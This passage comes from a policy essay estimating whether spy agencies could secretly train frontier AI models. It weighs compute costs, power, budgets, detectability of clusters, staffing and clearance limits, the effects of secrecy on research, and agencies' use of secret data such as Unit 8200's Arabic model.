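Cocks found his encryption method at home in one evening, and the Equation Group's main expense was skilled labor. A state that wanted its own frontier model would also need enormous quantities of chips and electricity, so past successes in cryptography and hacking are a poor guide to whether an agency could train one in secret.

The Manhattan Project is a closer precedent. During the Second World War the United States built factories and whole towns to make atomic bombs, employed more than 100,000 people, and hid the purpose from the public until August 1945. Hiding such a project was easier then, because nobody could buy satellite pictures of the sites and no private industry was competing for the same equipment, but Soviet spies still found out about it.

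### How much computing a training run takes

The amount of compute, or processing power, that goes into a training run is

training compute = chips × operations per second × utilization × seconds

The second term is the maximum number of arithmetic operations one chip can perform per second. Utilization is the share of that maximum the chips achieve. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another.

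Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Memphis, Tennessee, is one of the largest in the world. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated in 2025 that the planned build of 550,000 Nvidia chips would manage about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip. If all of them ran for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, at an assumed utilization of 40%, the total would be

550,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 4.3 × 10²⁷ operations

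Epoch AI also measures clusters in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's older H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. The plan for Colossus 2 is about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) repeated that target in May. A lab with one million could run dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at the same time.

The full site would draw about 1,564 megawatts, as much as 1.2 million average American homes. The 90-day run would use 3.4 million megawatt-hours, costing about $270 million at an assumed $80 per megawatt-hour. The hardware would cost far more, about $28 billion for Colossus 2 at the price of a planned Oracle cluster of 131,072 Nvidia B200 chips, which Epoch AI put at $6.6 billion, or about $50,000 a chip. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of the older Colossus 1 and part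 of Colossus 2, which is up to $3.7 billion for 90 days.

A program also needs compute for the experiments that come before the final run. Such experiments took most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). But a secret program would not have to serve the public. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and used roughly half of its computing that year to serve around a billion users. An agency with a few thousand users might have matched OpenAI's research with about 870,000 H100-equivalents, or $19 billion of hardware at the Oracle price. To keep pace, it would have had to go on buying, because OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025.

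### Public and private capacity

Governments and universities used to own most of the world's AI supercomputers. Epoch AI found that the private share of AI supercomputing power rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Public capacity grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, while private capacity grew by a factor of 2.7. Epoch AI could only count clusters it knew about, so these shares can't rule out a secret cluster.

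The acknowledged government machines are small by the labs' standards. El Capitan, which American scientists use to simulate nuclear weapons, cost $600 million, according to Uzwyshyn. That is about 2% of the estimated hardware cost of Colossus 2. In 2025, researchers at Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, used the Venado supercomputer to run o3, then one of OpenAI's best models. Running a finished model takes much less hardware than training one.

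Spending is just as lopsided. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX expected to spend up to $828 billion on data centers, chips and other capital projects in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The first four spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter alone, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

American intelligence has two budgets, and the government publishes only their totals. The request for the National Intelligence Program in fiscal 2027 was $81.9 billion, according to *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026), a notice from ODNI, which oversees the agencies. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* adds $50.0 billion, for a total of $131.9 billion. Four companies thus spent more on capital projects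 in three months than the government requested for all its intelligence work in a year.

This comparison makes a secret program look less affordable than it is, because a state would need to match only one lab. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly 5% of what the United States spends on defense. A president could pay for a rival to OpenAI, but finding the money inside the intelligence budget without drawing attention would be harder.

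The requested increase in the military intelligence budget leaves some room for suspicion. Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026) reports that Congress gave the program $30.9 billion for fiscal 2026. The request for the next year was $19.1 billion higher. That increase would just about buy the hardware for OpenAI's research computing at the end of 2025. It could equally pay for satellites or drones, and no public evidence connects it with training a model.

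The congressional intelligence committees are supposed to see what such an increase is for, but they evidently don't see everything. In July 2026 the House Intelligence Committee (2026) passed a bill that would forbid the agencies to conceal financial information from those committees, and cited a case of waste, fraud and abuse in the classified budgets. The same bill would significantly increase funding for "expanded access and use of frontier AI models", which would be a strange priority if the committee knew the government already had a better model.

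### The chip shortage on classified networks

In May 2026, current and former officials told The New York Times that the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request for advanced chips for the spy agencies. The Philadelphia Inquirer, which carried the story, reported that officials in the White House and Congress feared the agencies were falling behind in testing and using new models for top secret work. New models needed much more computing power than many experts had expected a year or two earlier, and the agencies had not set aside enough money for facilities that could supply it.

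Part of the $9 billion was for infrastructure to support Nvidia's Grace Blackwell superchip, which needs a lot of electricity and special liquid cooling. The newest versions of ChatGPT required this chip. Anthropic's Mythos ran better on it but could also use the previous generation of chips, which helps explain why the NSA could use Mythos while it was still waiting for the newest ChatGPT. Congress had not yet approved the $9 billion. Meanwhile, the administration was moving $800 million from other purposes to get computing capacity sooner.

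Money could not solve the problem quickly. The agencies run their classified models mainly on Amazon's cloud, in data centers that are physically separate from commercial ones, follow stricter security rules, and have networks designed never to connect to the public internet. Amazon and other providers cannot quickly convert ordinary data centers, so they would have to build new classified ones for the superchips. Analysts could do some work on unclassified networks, but former intelligence officials warned that this could expose secrets.

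The White House declined to discuss the shortfall and complained about "selectively sourced, unverified claims". Four days after the story appeared, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, urged congressional leaders to create a reserve of "strategic compute", comparable to the national petroleum reserve. He called Venado an exception and said the government had underinvested in such machines. His opinion would be weak evidence on its own, because OpenAI would gain customers from this policy, but it agrees with what the officials said.

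If the CIA or the NSA had owned a secret cluster large enough to train a frontier model, the agency could have run ChatGPT on a small part of it. The shortage is therefore good evidence that neither agency had such a cluster in May 2026. Compartmentalization weakens this inference a little, since the managers of a very secret program might refuse to lend chips to colleagues who did not know it existed. But an official senior enough to know about both the program and the shortage would have had to stay silent while the White House approved $9 billion for hardware the government already had.

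### What $9 billion buys

At the Oracle price, $9 billion would buy about 179,000 chips if the agencies spent all of it on hardware, but they would probably also have to pay for buildings and cooling. Google spent about 65% of its technical infrastructure money on servers and networking equipment in the third quarter of 2026, and the rest on data centers, according to Fitzgerald. With the same split, the agencies would get about 116,000 chips.

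| Cluster | Chips | Power | Hardware cost | Operations in 90 days at 40% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9 billion, including buildings | 116,000 | 230 MW | $5.9 billion | 8 × 10²⁶ |
| $9 billion, all on hardware | 179,000 | 360 MW | $9 billion | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| Colossus 2, planned build | 550,000 | 1,564 MW | $28 billion | 4.3 × 10²⁷ |

These are high estimates, because Grace Blackwell systems use more power per chip than the B200s in Oracle's plan and probably cost more. Even so, $9 billion would buy the agencies between 260,000 and 410,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI had about 386,000 at the end of 2024, more than a year before the agencies asked for the money.

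That would be enough to train a large model, if the agencies put all the chips in one place and used them for nothing else. Running a trained model takes, as a rule of thumb, about two operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) that it reads or writes. If a model uses 200 billion weights at a time, each token takes 4 × 10¹¹ operations. At only 10% utilization, 10,000 of the new chips could then produce about 5.6 million tokens a second, or 56 for each of 100,000 simultaneous users, which is faster than anyone can read.

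Analysts' chats with the models would therefore use less than a tenth of the chips. The agencies have bigger jobs for the rest, such as searching intercepted communications that no person has time to read. They also need separate equipment for networks at different levels of secrecy, so they would probably spread the chips over several sites. They can do this when running models because each copy needs only a small group of chips, whereas training normally requires the whole cluster to work together for months. The officials mentioned only testing and using companies' models when they described the request, but the agencies could also use some of the chips to train an existing model further on secret data.

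### What outsiders could detect

Counting chips would not reveal a secret cluster of 400,000 H100-equivalents, because the estimates are too uncertain. Epoch AI estimated that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 but that only 12 to 16 million were operating, because installation takes months. The difference of four to eight million is at least ten times as many as $9 billion would buy. Epoch's 90% range for the computing used by Google DeepMind alone is 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

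Ownership records are no more precise. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns a significant minority of the world's AI compute to a category called "Other" and leaves out chips smuggled into China. Companies in the supply chain know much more than researchers do. Nvidia knows how many chips it has delivered, but it often sells them to server assemblers, so it may not know who will use them. An agency that bought through several contractors could probably hide an order of this size from the public, and perhaps from Nvidia.

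A state could not hide the building so easily. A cluster of 230 to 360 megawatts needs a grid connection that could supply 180,000 to 280,000 homes, and a large cooling plant because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. Satellites can photograph the cooling equipment and substations and detect the heat. The local utility, construction workers, electricians and transformer suppliers would know about the demand years in advance.

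None of these people would necessarily know what the building was for. The United States has many large data centers, and an agency could let everyone assume that its own was just another one. Epoch AI's public map shows many of the biggest, but in early 2026 it still covered only a minority of the world's AI compute. Most of what it missed belonged to companies that had little reason to hide. Researchers who cannot yet locate most ordinary data centers are unlikely to notice one whose stated tenant is false.

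A gigawatt site is much harder to disguise, because few sites are that large and analysts study each of them closely. At Abilene, Texas, where Oracle is building for OpenAI, outside analysts have estimated the campus's power supply and how many chips of each generation it will hold. OpenAI and its partners advertised that project, so these estimates don't prove that the same analysts would have found a hidden one. Still, an unexplained building of that size would attract questions about its owner. Hiding a competitive cluster should also get harder as power needs grow. According to a summary of Epoch AI's research republished by Human Progress, the power needs of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every year, a trend that would bring the largest to 9 gigawatts by 2030.

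People may be more likely than satellites to expose a secret cluster. Officials told reporters about the secret $9 billion request before Congress had approved it. A foreign intelligence service would also look harder than any research group, with better satellites and its own informants. China could therefore know about a U.S. cluster that is still secret from the American public.

A program using tens of megawatts could plausibly stay hidden for years. One using a few hundred megawatts could keep its purpose secret but probably couldn't hide the building. A separate government site as large as Colossus 2 seems very unlikely to stay hidden for long.

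### Ways around the hardware problem

A state doesn't have to own a site like that. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, and the five best-equipped frontier developers were probably using less than half of the world total. An agency could rent some of the rest through a front company. A single contract with SpaceX gave Anthropic all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, which shows how fast a tenant can obtain that much compute. Pretraining on public text involves no secret data, so the agency could do it outside the classified networks if it was willing to trust the cloud company with its methods and weights. But it would be bidding against the labs, whose demand helped raise chip rental prices by about 30% in early 2026.

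A state could also divide the training among several sites. Ten sites of 36 megawatts each would attract less attention than one of 360. But the sites must keep their copies of the model in agreement. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 16 trillion bits, which need 16 seconds to cross a link that carries a trillion bits a second. If the sites exchanged everything after every 20 seconds of work, they would spend almost half their time communicating. If they did so every ten minutes, they would spend less than 3% of their time on it, but the copies would drift apart between exchanges, which can make the training less effective. Splitting the cluster also doesn't reduce the number of chips, and it involves more buildings, more utilities and more local workers who might talk.

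A more efficient training method would change this assessment most. An agency whose method needed a tenth of the compute could match the 90-day run on Colossus 2 with 55,000 chips, about 156 megawatts of power and $2.8 billion of hardware. If the method needed a hundredth, the agency would need only 5,500 chips and 16 megawatts, which an ordinary government data center could accommodate.

But such a method is hard to find by theory alone. Researchers discover what works in training largely by trying it, which is why experiments used so much of OpenAI's computing. An agency with a hundredth of a lab's chips could run far fewer experiments. Even if it found the method, its advantage would be short-lived unless it kept making discoveries or buying hardware. If a lab's computing power quadruples every year, as OpenAI's did, it grows a hundredfold in about three years and four months, so the lab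 could erode the agency's advantage without finding the secret method or making any improvements of its own.

The most practical way to hide a large run is probably inside a company's data center, with the company's knowledge. The chips, the power and the building would have a public explanation, and only the customer's work would be secret. Companies are already building such facilities. In June 2026 Amazon launched a cloud for contractors' classified work and offered intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits (Konkel, 2026, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads*). A month later the cloud company CoreWeave and the defense contractor Leidos announced that they would run CoreWeave's AI cloud in data centers accredited for secret work (Constantin, 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*).

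The shortage in May suggests that classified clouds did not yet have many of the newest chips. As these clouds get more of them, outsiders will find it harder to tell from the hardware whether an agency is running a lab's model or training its own. But a few managers at the cloud company would know how many chips the agency was using and for how long. Months of continuous work on one large cluster would look much more like training than like analysts asking a model questions.

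## Staff, clearances and compartments: whether secrecy slows AI research

A secret program with enough chips would still need people who know how to train a frontier model. Most of them work for the labs, and an agency would have to recruit them under rules about pay, citizenship and background checks that the labs mostly don't face.

### Pay

*Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compensation costs averaged $106,920 per employee per month in the third quarter of 2026. That is about $1.28 million a year, averaged over all staff, not only researchers. The top salary on the General Schedule, the pay scale for most white-collar federal employees, was $195,200 in 2025. The NSA has its own pay system, but its grades are similar.

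The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap. Pay at AI companies usually includes a lot of stock, which can lose its value, and a federal salary comes with a pension. But even a lab employee paid half of Anthropic's average would take a large pay cut to join the government.

Congress could fund competitive pay for a small team. At Anthropic's average, 1,000 researchers would cost $1.28 billion a year, about 1% of the government's fiscal 2027 intelligence budget request. Pay law is the obstacle, but agencies can partly avoid it by hiring through contractors, who may pay more. Very high pay doesn't always keep people. Kabir mentions a researcher who joined Meta for a package reportedly worth over $1 billion and left after a year.

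Agencies can offer work that is illegal anywhere else. An NSA employee can legally break into a foreign government's network or read its intercepted messages, and some of this work is closed even to contractors with clearances. This appeals to hackers and codebreakers, but less to someone who wants to train the largest possible model, because the labs have far more chips.

### Clearances and citizenship

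In 2024 the US government took roughly eight months, on average, to process a new top secret clearance, and a good AI researcher can find another job in much less time. NSA applicants also take a polygraph test. Vetting is even stricter for the agency's elite hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations (TAO), where current and former hackers said that certifying a new operator can take more than a year on top of that (Matishak, 2026, *NSA to host a hacker reunion in bid to rebuild secretive unit*). The cybersecurity agency CISA also had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance in September 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

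Citizenship probably excludes more people than slow paperwork does. Only US citizens can hold a US security clearance, apart from rare exceptions that do not extend to top secret material, and GCHQ requires its staff to be British. Among leading authors at the AI conference NeurIPS 2022 who worked at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degrees in China and 37% in the United States, according to the think tank MacroPolo. Some of the 63% who had studied abroad had presumably become US citizens since, so the share an agency could not hire was smaller than that, but still large.

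*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) draws on more than 100 interviews to examine how the United States could run and secure a national AI project. It reports that a large fraction of frontier researchers in American labs are Chinese nationals and describes this as a serious espionage risk. If the government removed these researchers for this reason, it would lose many of the people it needed most.

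The government could also relax the citizenship rule. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he started the first nuclear reactor for the Manhattan Project in December 1942, a year after Italy declared war on the United States. A president who thought AI was as urgent as the atomic bomb could probably admit a few dozen foreigners, but admitting hundreds without anyone noticing would be harder.

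### The NSA's cuts and its attempt to rehire

The NSA lost about 2,100 people in 2025, or 8% of its workforce, during the Trump administration's push to shrink the government. That would mean a workforce of about 26,000, but Defense One (2025) cites a Maryland fact sheet that put it at 39,000. The official number is secret, and the two figures may count different groups.

The Pentagon, the NSA's parent department, was shrinking too. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that the Pentagon approved about 53,200 deferred resignations and hired about 59,500 fewer civilians in 2025 than in recent years. The CIA planned to cut around 1,200 positions, or 5%, according to a Washington Post report relayed by SOFX. Nextgov/FCW's *A leadership vacuum and staff cuts threaten NSA morale, operational strength* (November 2025) described the effect on the NSA staff who stayed.

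In August 2026 the NSA tried to rehire some of them, inviting former TAO hackers to a reunion at Fort Meade with a tour of their new building and a recruiting pitch from the deputy director. Many still had active clearances, so the agency could skip much of the vetting. *Trump’s Spy Agency ‘Begging’ Ex-Staff to Return Amid Massive Overhaul* (Francis, 2026) quotes a former official as saying the NSA was "begging people to come back, especially leaders". By November the agency had begun a wider recruitment drive, according to Intelligence Online's *En parallèle de sa réorganisation, la NSA relance ses embauches* (2026).

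These reports do not show that the NSA lost its best technical people. TAO once had more than 2,000 staff, and a former official told Matishak that only "low dozens" left in 2025. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the agency's AI researchers left.

The reorganization that accompanied the hiring is more informative about AI. Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, reported in September that the NSA was replacing its directorates with five centers, including one for AI, and wanted them all fully working by January 2027. The director, General Joshua Rudd, expected the speed of the change to "break things". Current and former officials regard the last reorganization on this scale, a decade earlier, as a failure. An agency with a large and successful secret AI program could still set up such a center, perhaps to bring existing teams together, but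 it would be taking a considerable risk with that program.

### How compartments could slow research

Compartmentalization limits whom cleared researchers can talk to. Suppose an agency puts 100 researchers into ten compartments of ten. The number of pairs who can exchange ideas falls from 4,950 to 450, or 9% of the original number. If solving a problem takes facts known to two different researchers, they will probably be in different compartments, and neither will know whom to ask.

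Teams that cannot talk to each other may also do the same work twice. They are especially likely to repeat each other's failures, because people have less reason to circulate a result that didn't work. Not knowing about earlier failures can occasionally help a researcher, as Cocks thought it had helped him, but repeating a failed AI experiment can occupy thousands of chips for weeks.

A secret result also gets fewer critics. If each reader independently has a 1% chance of noticing a particular mistake, the chance that at least one of *n* readers notices it is

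1 − 0.99ⁿ

Ten colleagues would catch it about 10% of the time, and 300 outside readers about 95% of the time. Real readers are not independent, and a good colleague is worth many casual readers, but a large audience still has an advantage. Outsiders can also try a published method on their own data and hardware. A training trick that works on one model often fails on another, and a secret team may find this out only after using up its computing budget.

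Software approval also causes delays. AI researchers depend on a large collection of free software that changes constantly, but officials have to approve each program before anyone can run it on a classified network. Nicolas Chaillan, who founded a company that supplies AI to the Pentagon, told German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, that the approval process was a "compliance nightmare". His company benefited from the problem, and approval can be quick, as it was for the Pentagon's version of Gemini. But Gemini was one product from a large supplier, while a research team might need hundreds of small programs from unfamiliar developers.

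AI assistants make compartments harder to maintain. An assistant trained on all of an agency's files could reveal any of them to any user, and then "compartmentalization goes out the window", as the former CIA analyst Brian Raymond told German. Agencies can avoid this by keeping secret documents out of the training data. When an analyst asks a question, the system searches only the documents she is allowed to see and passes the relevant ones to the model. This protects the secrets, but it also prevents the assistant from connecting facts from different compartments, which is one of the most useful things it could do for a researcher.

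Finally, secrecy limits what staff can publish. They may release some unclassified papers after review, but a young researcher who hopes to become well known, or to move later to a university or a lab, has a good reason to work elsewhere.

### Secret patents in the Second World War

How much any of this matters is hard to measure, because nobody can run the same project once in secret and once in the open. The best available evidence comes from inventions that the US government made secret and then released almost all at once.

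During World War II, the US Patent Office ordered about 11,200 patent applications to be kept secret, including some on radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. It lifted nearly all the orders on November 30, 1945, so an invention could have been secret for anywhere from a few months to five years, depending on its date. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) compared secret patents with others from the same year and technical field, and checked how the gap in later citations changed with the length of secrecy. Simply comparing the citations of secret and other patents would have been misleading because officials picked the more important inventions, and secret patents eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations as typical ones.

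The longer inventions from firms outside the government's wartime research effort stayed secret, the less others built on them. These firms' secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited than those from 1940, which had been secret for longer, after allowing for general differences between the years. The extra citations came mainly from patents that other firms filed three or four years later. Gross concluded that secrecy had prevented a generation of follow-on inventions but had not caused people to forget the originals permanently.

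He found that secrecy had no detectable effect on the patents of the government's own research contractors, who could ask permission to share a secret invention with people who needed it, especially military suppliers. Secrecy also did not reduce how often firms cited their own earlier patents, so it mostly hindered people who had no access to the secret inventions.

This only weakly supports the claim that secrecy slows a secret program. It suggests that well-connected insiders can keep building on their own work while outsiders fall behind, which is roughly what someone who believes in a hidden state lead would expect. But citations show only whether anyone built on an invention, not whether the contractors would have moved faster if outsiders had been free to help them. Gross also left out the Manhattan Project's patents, which stayed secret for much longer.

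His results for firms are more worrying for a government that wants to control corporate research. Firms that received many secrecy orders tended to leave the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small firms without a government customer. The clearance requirements that the NSA proposed in 2026 for the labs' cryptographers could similarly lead some companies to work on something else.

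### Scientists cut off from foreign research

In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) studied what happens to researchers who lose access to other people's work. When the First World War began, scientists in the Allied countries and those in Germany and its partners could no longer easily get each other's journals, and an Allied boycott prolonged the split after the war. The share of citations going to recent work from the other side fell by about 85%. Citations to foreign work from before the war did not fall disproportionately, so the scientists were probably unaware of the new research and not just refusing to cite it.

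The study then compared scientists who had relied on the enemy's best research, such as American biochemists, with scientists who had relied on research from their own country, such as American biologists. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Losing access to the top 1% of research did at least twice as much damage as losing access to the top 3% or 5%. Researchers with above-average output had a drop in papers 5 to 15 times as large as the rest, although they had published more to begin with. The results held when the study allowed for wartime disruption and left out chemists, many of whom had gone to work on weapons.

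A cleared researcher can read everything the public can, so he is not cut off in this way. The study matters for him for two other reasons. If compartments keep the agency's best people from seeing the best work in the next compartment, those people may lose much more than the average employee. Agency researchers also cannot read what the labs don't publish. Harris and Harris point out that US intelligence agencies do not spy on American companies but China does, so Chinese intelligence may sometimes know more about an American lab's latest advances than the US government does.

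### The dispute over the Manhattan Project

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, called compartmentalization the heart of its security. He also thought it made people more efficient because they had to concentrate on their own jobs. The physicist Leo Szilard thought it had done great harm. He told Congress after the war that scientists had taken about 18 months longer to recognize that light uranium could be used in a bomb, because the people who held the two halves of the argument were in different compartments.

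Both men had a stake in the dispute, since Groves was defending his own policy and Szilard had fought him for years. Before Groves arrived, Szilard had urged physicists to stop publishing on nuclear fission, so he objected to secrecy among colleagues more than to secrecy from the outside world.

Richard Feynman told a story that supports Szilard. At Los Alamos he supervised young soldiers who ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers were for. They had finished three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to tell them about the bomb, they finished nine in three months, nine times the rate. Some of the improvement must have come from practice and better methods, but Feynman said the soldiers invented many of those methods once they understood the purpose.

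Los Alamos was less compartmentalized than Groves wanted. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, held a weekly meeting where scientists could discuss problems from across the laboratory. This probably made the work faster, but it also meant that more people knew secrets they could leak. Two of the most damaging Soviet spies, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, worked there.

The project tested a bomb in July 1945, less than three years after Groves took over. Even if Szilard was right about the 18 months, secrecy did not stop the United States from being first. But the project had an enormous budget, and it had no open competitors because physicists in other countries had also stopped publishing. A secret AI program would compete with companies working at full speed.

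### Secret projects that moved fast

Some later projects were very quick. President Eisenhower approved the U-2 spy plane in November 1954, and Lockheed flew it the following August. He approved the Corona spy satellites in February 1958, and the first film came back from orbit in August 1960, after a long run of failures. In both cases a small group had money, authority and few outsiders to satisfy, and secrecy may even have helped by keeping other officials from interfering.

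These were engineering projects with a clear goal. Lockheed's designers knew roughly what a high-altitude aircraft needed and could put the necessary experts in one compartment. A team building a known kind of AI model for a particular task could probably work this way too. This approach is less promising for discovering new training methods, because nobody can say in advance whose knowledge will be relevant.

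Secret programs also gain because information flows one way. An agency's researchers can use everything published as well as the agency's own secrets, while outsiders have to rediscover those secrets. This is why NSA cryptographers could never fall far behind the universities for long.

Agencies and frontier labs can both read public research, so an agency leads in knowledge only if its secret research is worth more than what the lab knows and hasn't published. In the 1970s, companies had almost no unpublished knowledge about most of cryptography, because few of them did secret research on it. Frontier labs have a lot of unpublished knowledge about AI. Much of it is practical skill that researchers get from running large experiments and rarely write down, so an agency cannot acquire it by reading.

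### The labs' own secrecy

L has been growing as the labs publish less. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 in March 2023 left out the model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had restricted work on its reasoning model o1 to approved staff, who had to check that a colleague was on the list before discussing the project in a shared office.

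The labs therefore now share some of the agencies' problems. They have fewer outside critics, and several companies can each spend heavily to discover the same thing. But their secrets leak to one another more easily. California courts generally will not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so a researcher can move directly from one lab to another. She is not allowed to take documents, but she remembers which ideas failed. An NSA employee can also resign and join a lab, but she must keep the agency's classified information secret for as long as it stays classified.

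The agencies also suffer because the labs publish less. In 2020 a cleared researcher could learn most of what the labs knew by reading their papers, but by 2026 he needed their cooperation. Rudd told Congress in his *GEN Rudd Witness Statement* that the NSA's AI work required collaboration with the private sector as well as a highly skilled workforce.

### AI systems as researchers

AI systems that do research could solve much of an agency's staffing problem. The agency would need fewer researchers who command million-dollar salaries and must meet citizenship requirements. Once it has approved a model for secret work, it can run thousands of copies, with a separate one in every compartment. An agency could use a model like Mythos to do original cryptanalysis with few experts, as Anthropic did with HAWK, though it would still need people able to check the results.

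The labs are betting that they can use AI to build better AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, summarizes this as Anthropic's core business plan, "closing the loop". Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do so. Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

Whether automation helps an agency catch up depends mainly on its chips. Suppose a lab has 2,000 human researchers and runs AI systems that do the work of another 20,000, while an agency has 200 human researchers.

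| | Lab | Agency with as many chips | Agency with a tenth of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 2,000 | 200 | 200 |
| AI systems, in equivalent researchers | 20,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Total | 22,000 | 20,200 | 2,200 |
| Lab's advantage | | 1.1 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

Before automation, the lab had ten times as many researchers as the agency. Once AI does the research, that advantage almost disappears if both have equal computing power, but if the agency has a tenth of the lab's chips, it is exactly as far behind as before. In practice the agency would be even further behind, because the automated researchers also need chips for their experiments and the lab can use its newest model before anyone else has it.

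The $9 billion that the spy agencies requested in 2026 is about 1% of Anthropic's commitments, though those cover a longer period. Automated research therefore seems likely to widen the labs' lead in general models. It should help agencies more with problems that need little computing but a lot of secret background knowledge, because a few cleared experts could then do the work of a large department.

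Automating AI research would also make a secret program easier to hide. An agency today would have to recruit hundreds of researchers, and their former colleagues would notice them leaving. If AI systems did most of the research, a few dozen people might be enough to run the program, so fewer people could resign, talk to a reporter or spy for someone else.

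## Secret data and specialized cyber tools against general frontier models

An agency can have the best AI for a particular job without having the best general model. It could connect a modest model, perhaps an open-weight one that anyone can download, to resources no company has, such as intercepted communications, maps of foreign networks, private exploits and records of past operations. This is the most plausible way for an agency to be ahead of the labs in any area today.

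How much secret data helps depends on the model that uses it. If a model must complete ten steps to break into a network and succeeds at each one 80% of the time, its chance of finishing is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If stolen passwords and an accurate map of the network remove four steps, the chance rises to 0.8⁶, or about 26%.

| Success rate at each step | Ten steps, no secret data | Six steps, with secret data |
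|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 26% |
| 90% | 35% | 53% |
| 95% | 60% | 74% |

These numbers are invented, and real steps are not independent. But they show how an outsider with a 90% model and no secrets can beat an agency with an 80% model and the secrets. The agency can regain its advantage by getting the better model too.

### How an agency could use its secrets

The agency could train a finished model further on secret text, which is a good way to teach it a dialect, a military's abbreviations or an obscure file format. This works less well for individual facts, because the model may confuse them, cannot reliably show where it learned them, and needs more training when they change. Training on secret text also weakens compartments, but Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst, told German that withholding data can make a model less useful: "You don't feed it enough and then it can't do its job."

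The alternative is retrieval, which keeps the secrets out of the training data. The software indexes documents by meaning as well as by keyword, so an analyst can find a message about a "shipment" by asking about weapons. She can use an intercept from that morning and check the original text. But the model receives only what the search finds. If the answer depends on small clues in hundreds of documents, the search may miss some of them, and a weak model may fail to connect the rest.

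A model can also operate tools, and with a private exploit even a mediocre model could enter a system it could not break into by itself. However, network maps go out of date, and exploits stop working, as the Equation Group's did. A model's mistake could also crash a target and reveal a tool that took a year to build. An agency would probably make a person approve each important action, which would reduce the speed that made automation attractive.

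Feedback from real operations may be the rarest resource. An agency knows which of its intrusions went unnoticed for years, and it could reward a model for choosing similar actions. But real operations are few, slow and ambiguous. When an implant stops responding, the target may have discovered it or may have thrown the computer away. A lab can repeat a simulated attack as often as it likes. The median cost of a successful attack in one 2026 test was $168, and at that price 10,000 runs would cost about $1.7 million. An agency can't attack the same ministry 10,000 times, but it could use its maps to build a simulated copy of the ministry's network and practice on that.

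Companies also have secret data. Software makers can search their unpublished source code, and cloud and security firms see attacks on millions of customers. The agencies' most exclusive data concerns their own operations and foreign governments' private communications.

### Unit 8200's Arabic model

The best-documented model built on intercepted communications comes from Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, relied on three security sources and a public lecture by Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, who presented himself as the project's leader.

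Sayedoff said that the army set up a team to study generative AI when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The team made little progress at first. OpenAI refused to give the unit direct access to its model or let it integrate the model into an internal system with no internet connection. Existing models understood standard Arabic, the language of newspapers and official speeches, but not the dialects people use on the phone. The unit wanted a model that understood Palestinian Arabic and, according to The Jerusalem Post, Lebanese dialects as well.

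One source put the training data at 100 billion words of Arabic, partly from mass surveillance of Palestinians. Ordinary conversations with no intelligence value were useful because few transcripts of them exist online. A researcher at Human Rights Watch objected that the army was using highly personal information from people suspected of no crime to build a tool that could later cast suspicion on them.

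The unit lacked people who knew how to build large language models. After the Gaza war began in October 2023, it recruited reservists from companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft. The co-chief executive of AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer of language models, confirmed that some of his employees had worked on the project during reserve duty. One security source said the reservists brought knowledge previously limited to a very exclusive group of companies.

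Nobody has publicly identified the base model, if the unit used one. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, three times as many as running the model. Suppose the unit started with an open-weight model of 70 billion weights and that each Arabic word came to two tokens. Training on all 100 billion words would then need

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (200 × 10⁹) = 8.4 × 10²² operations

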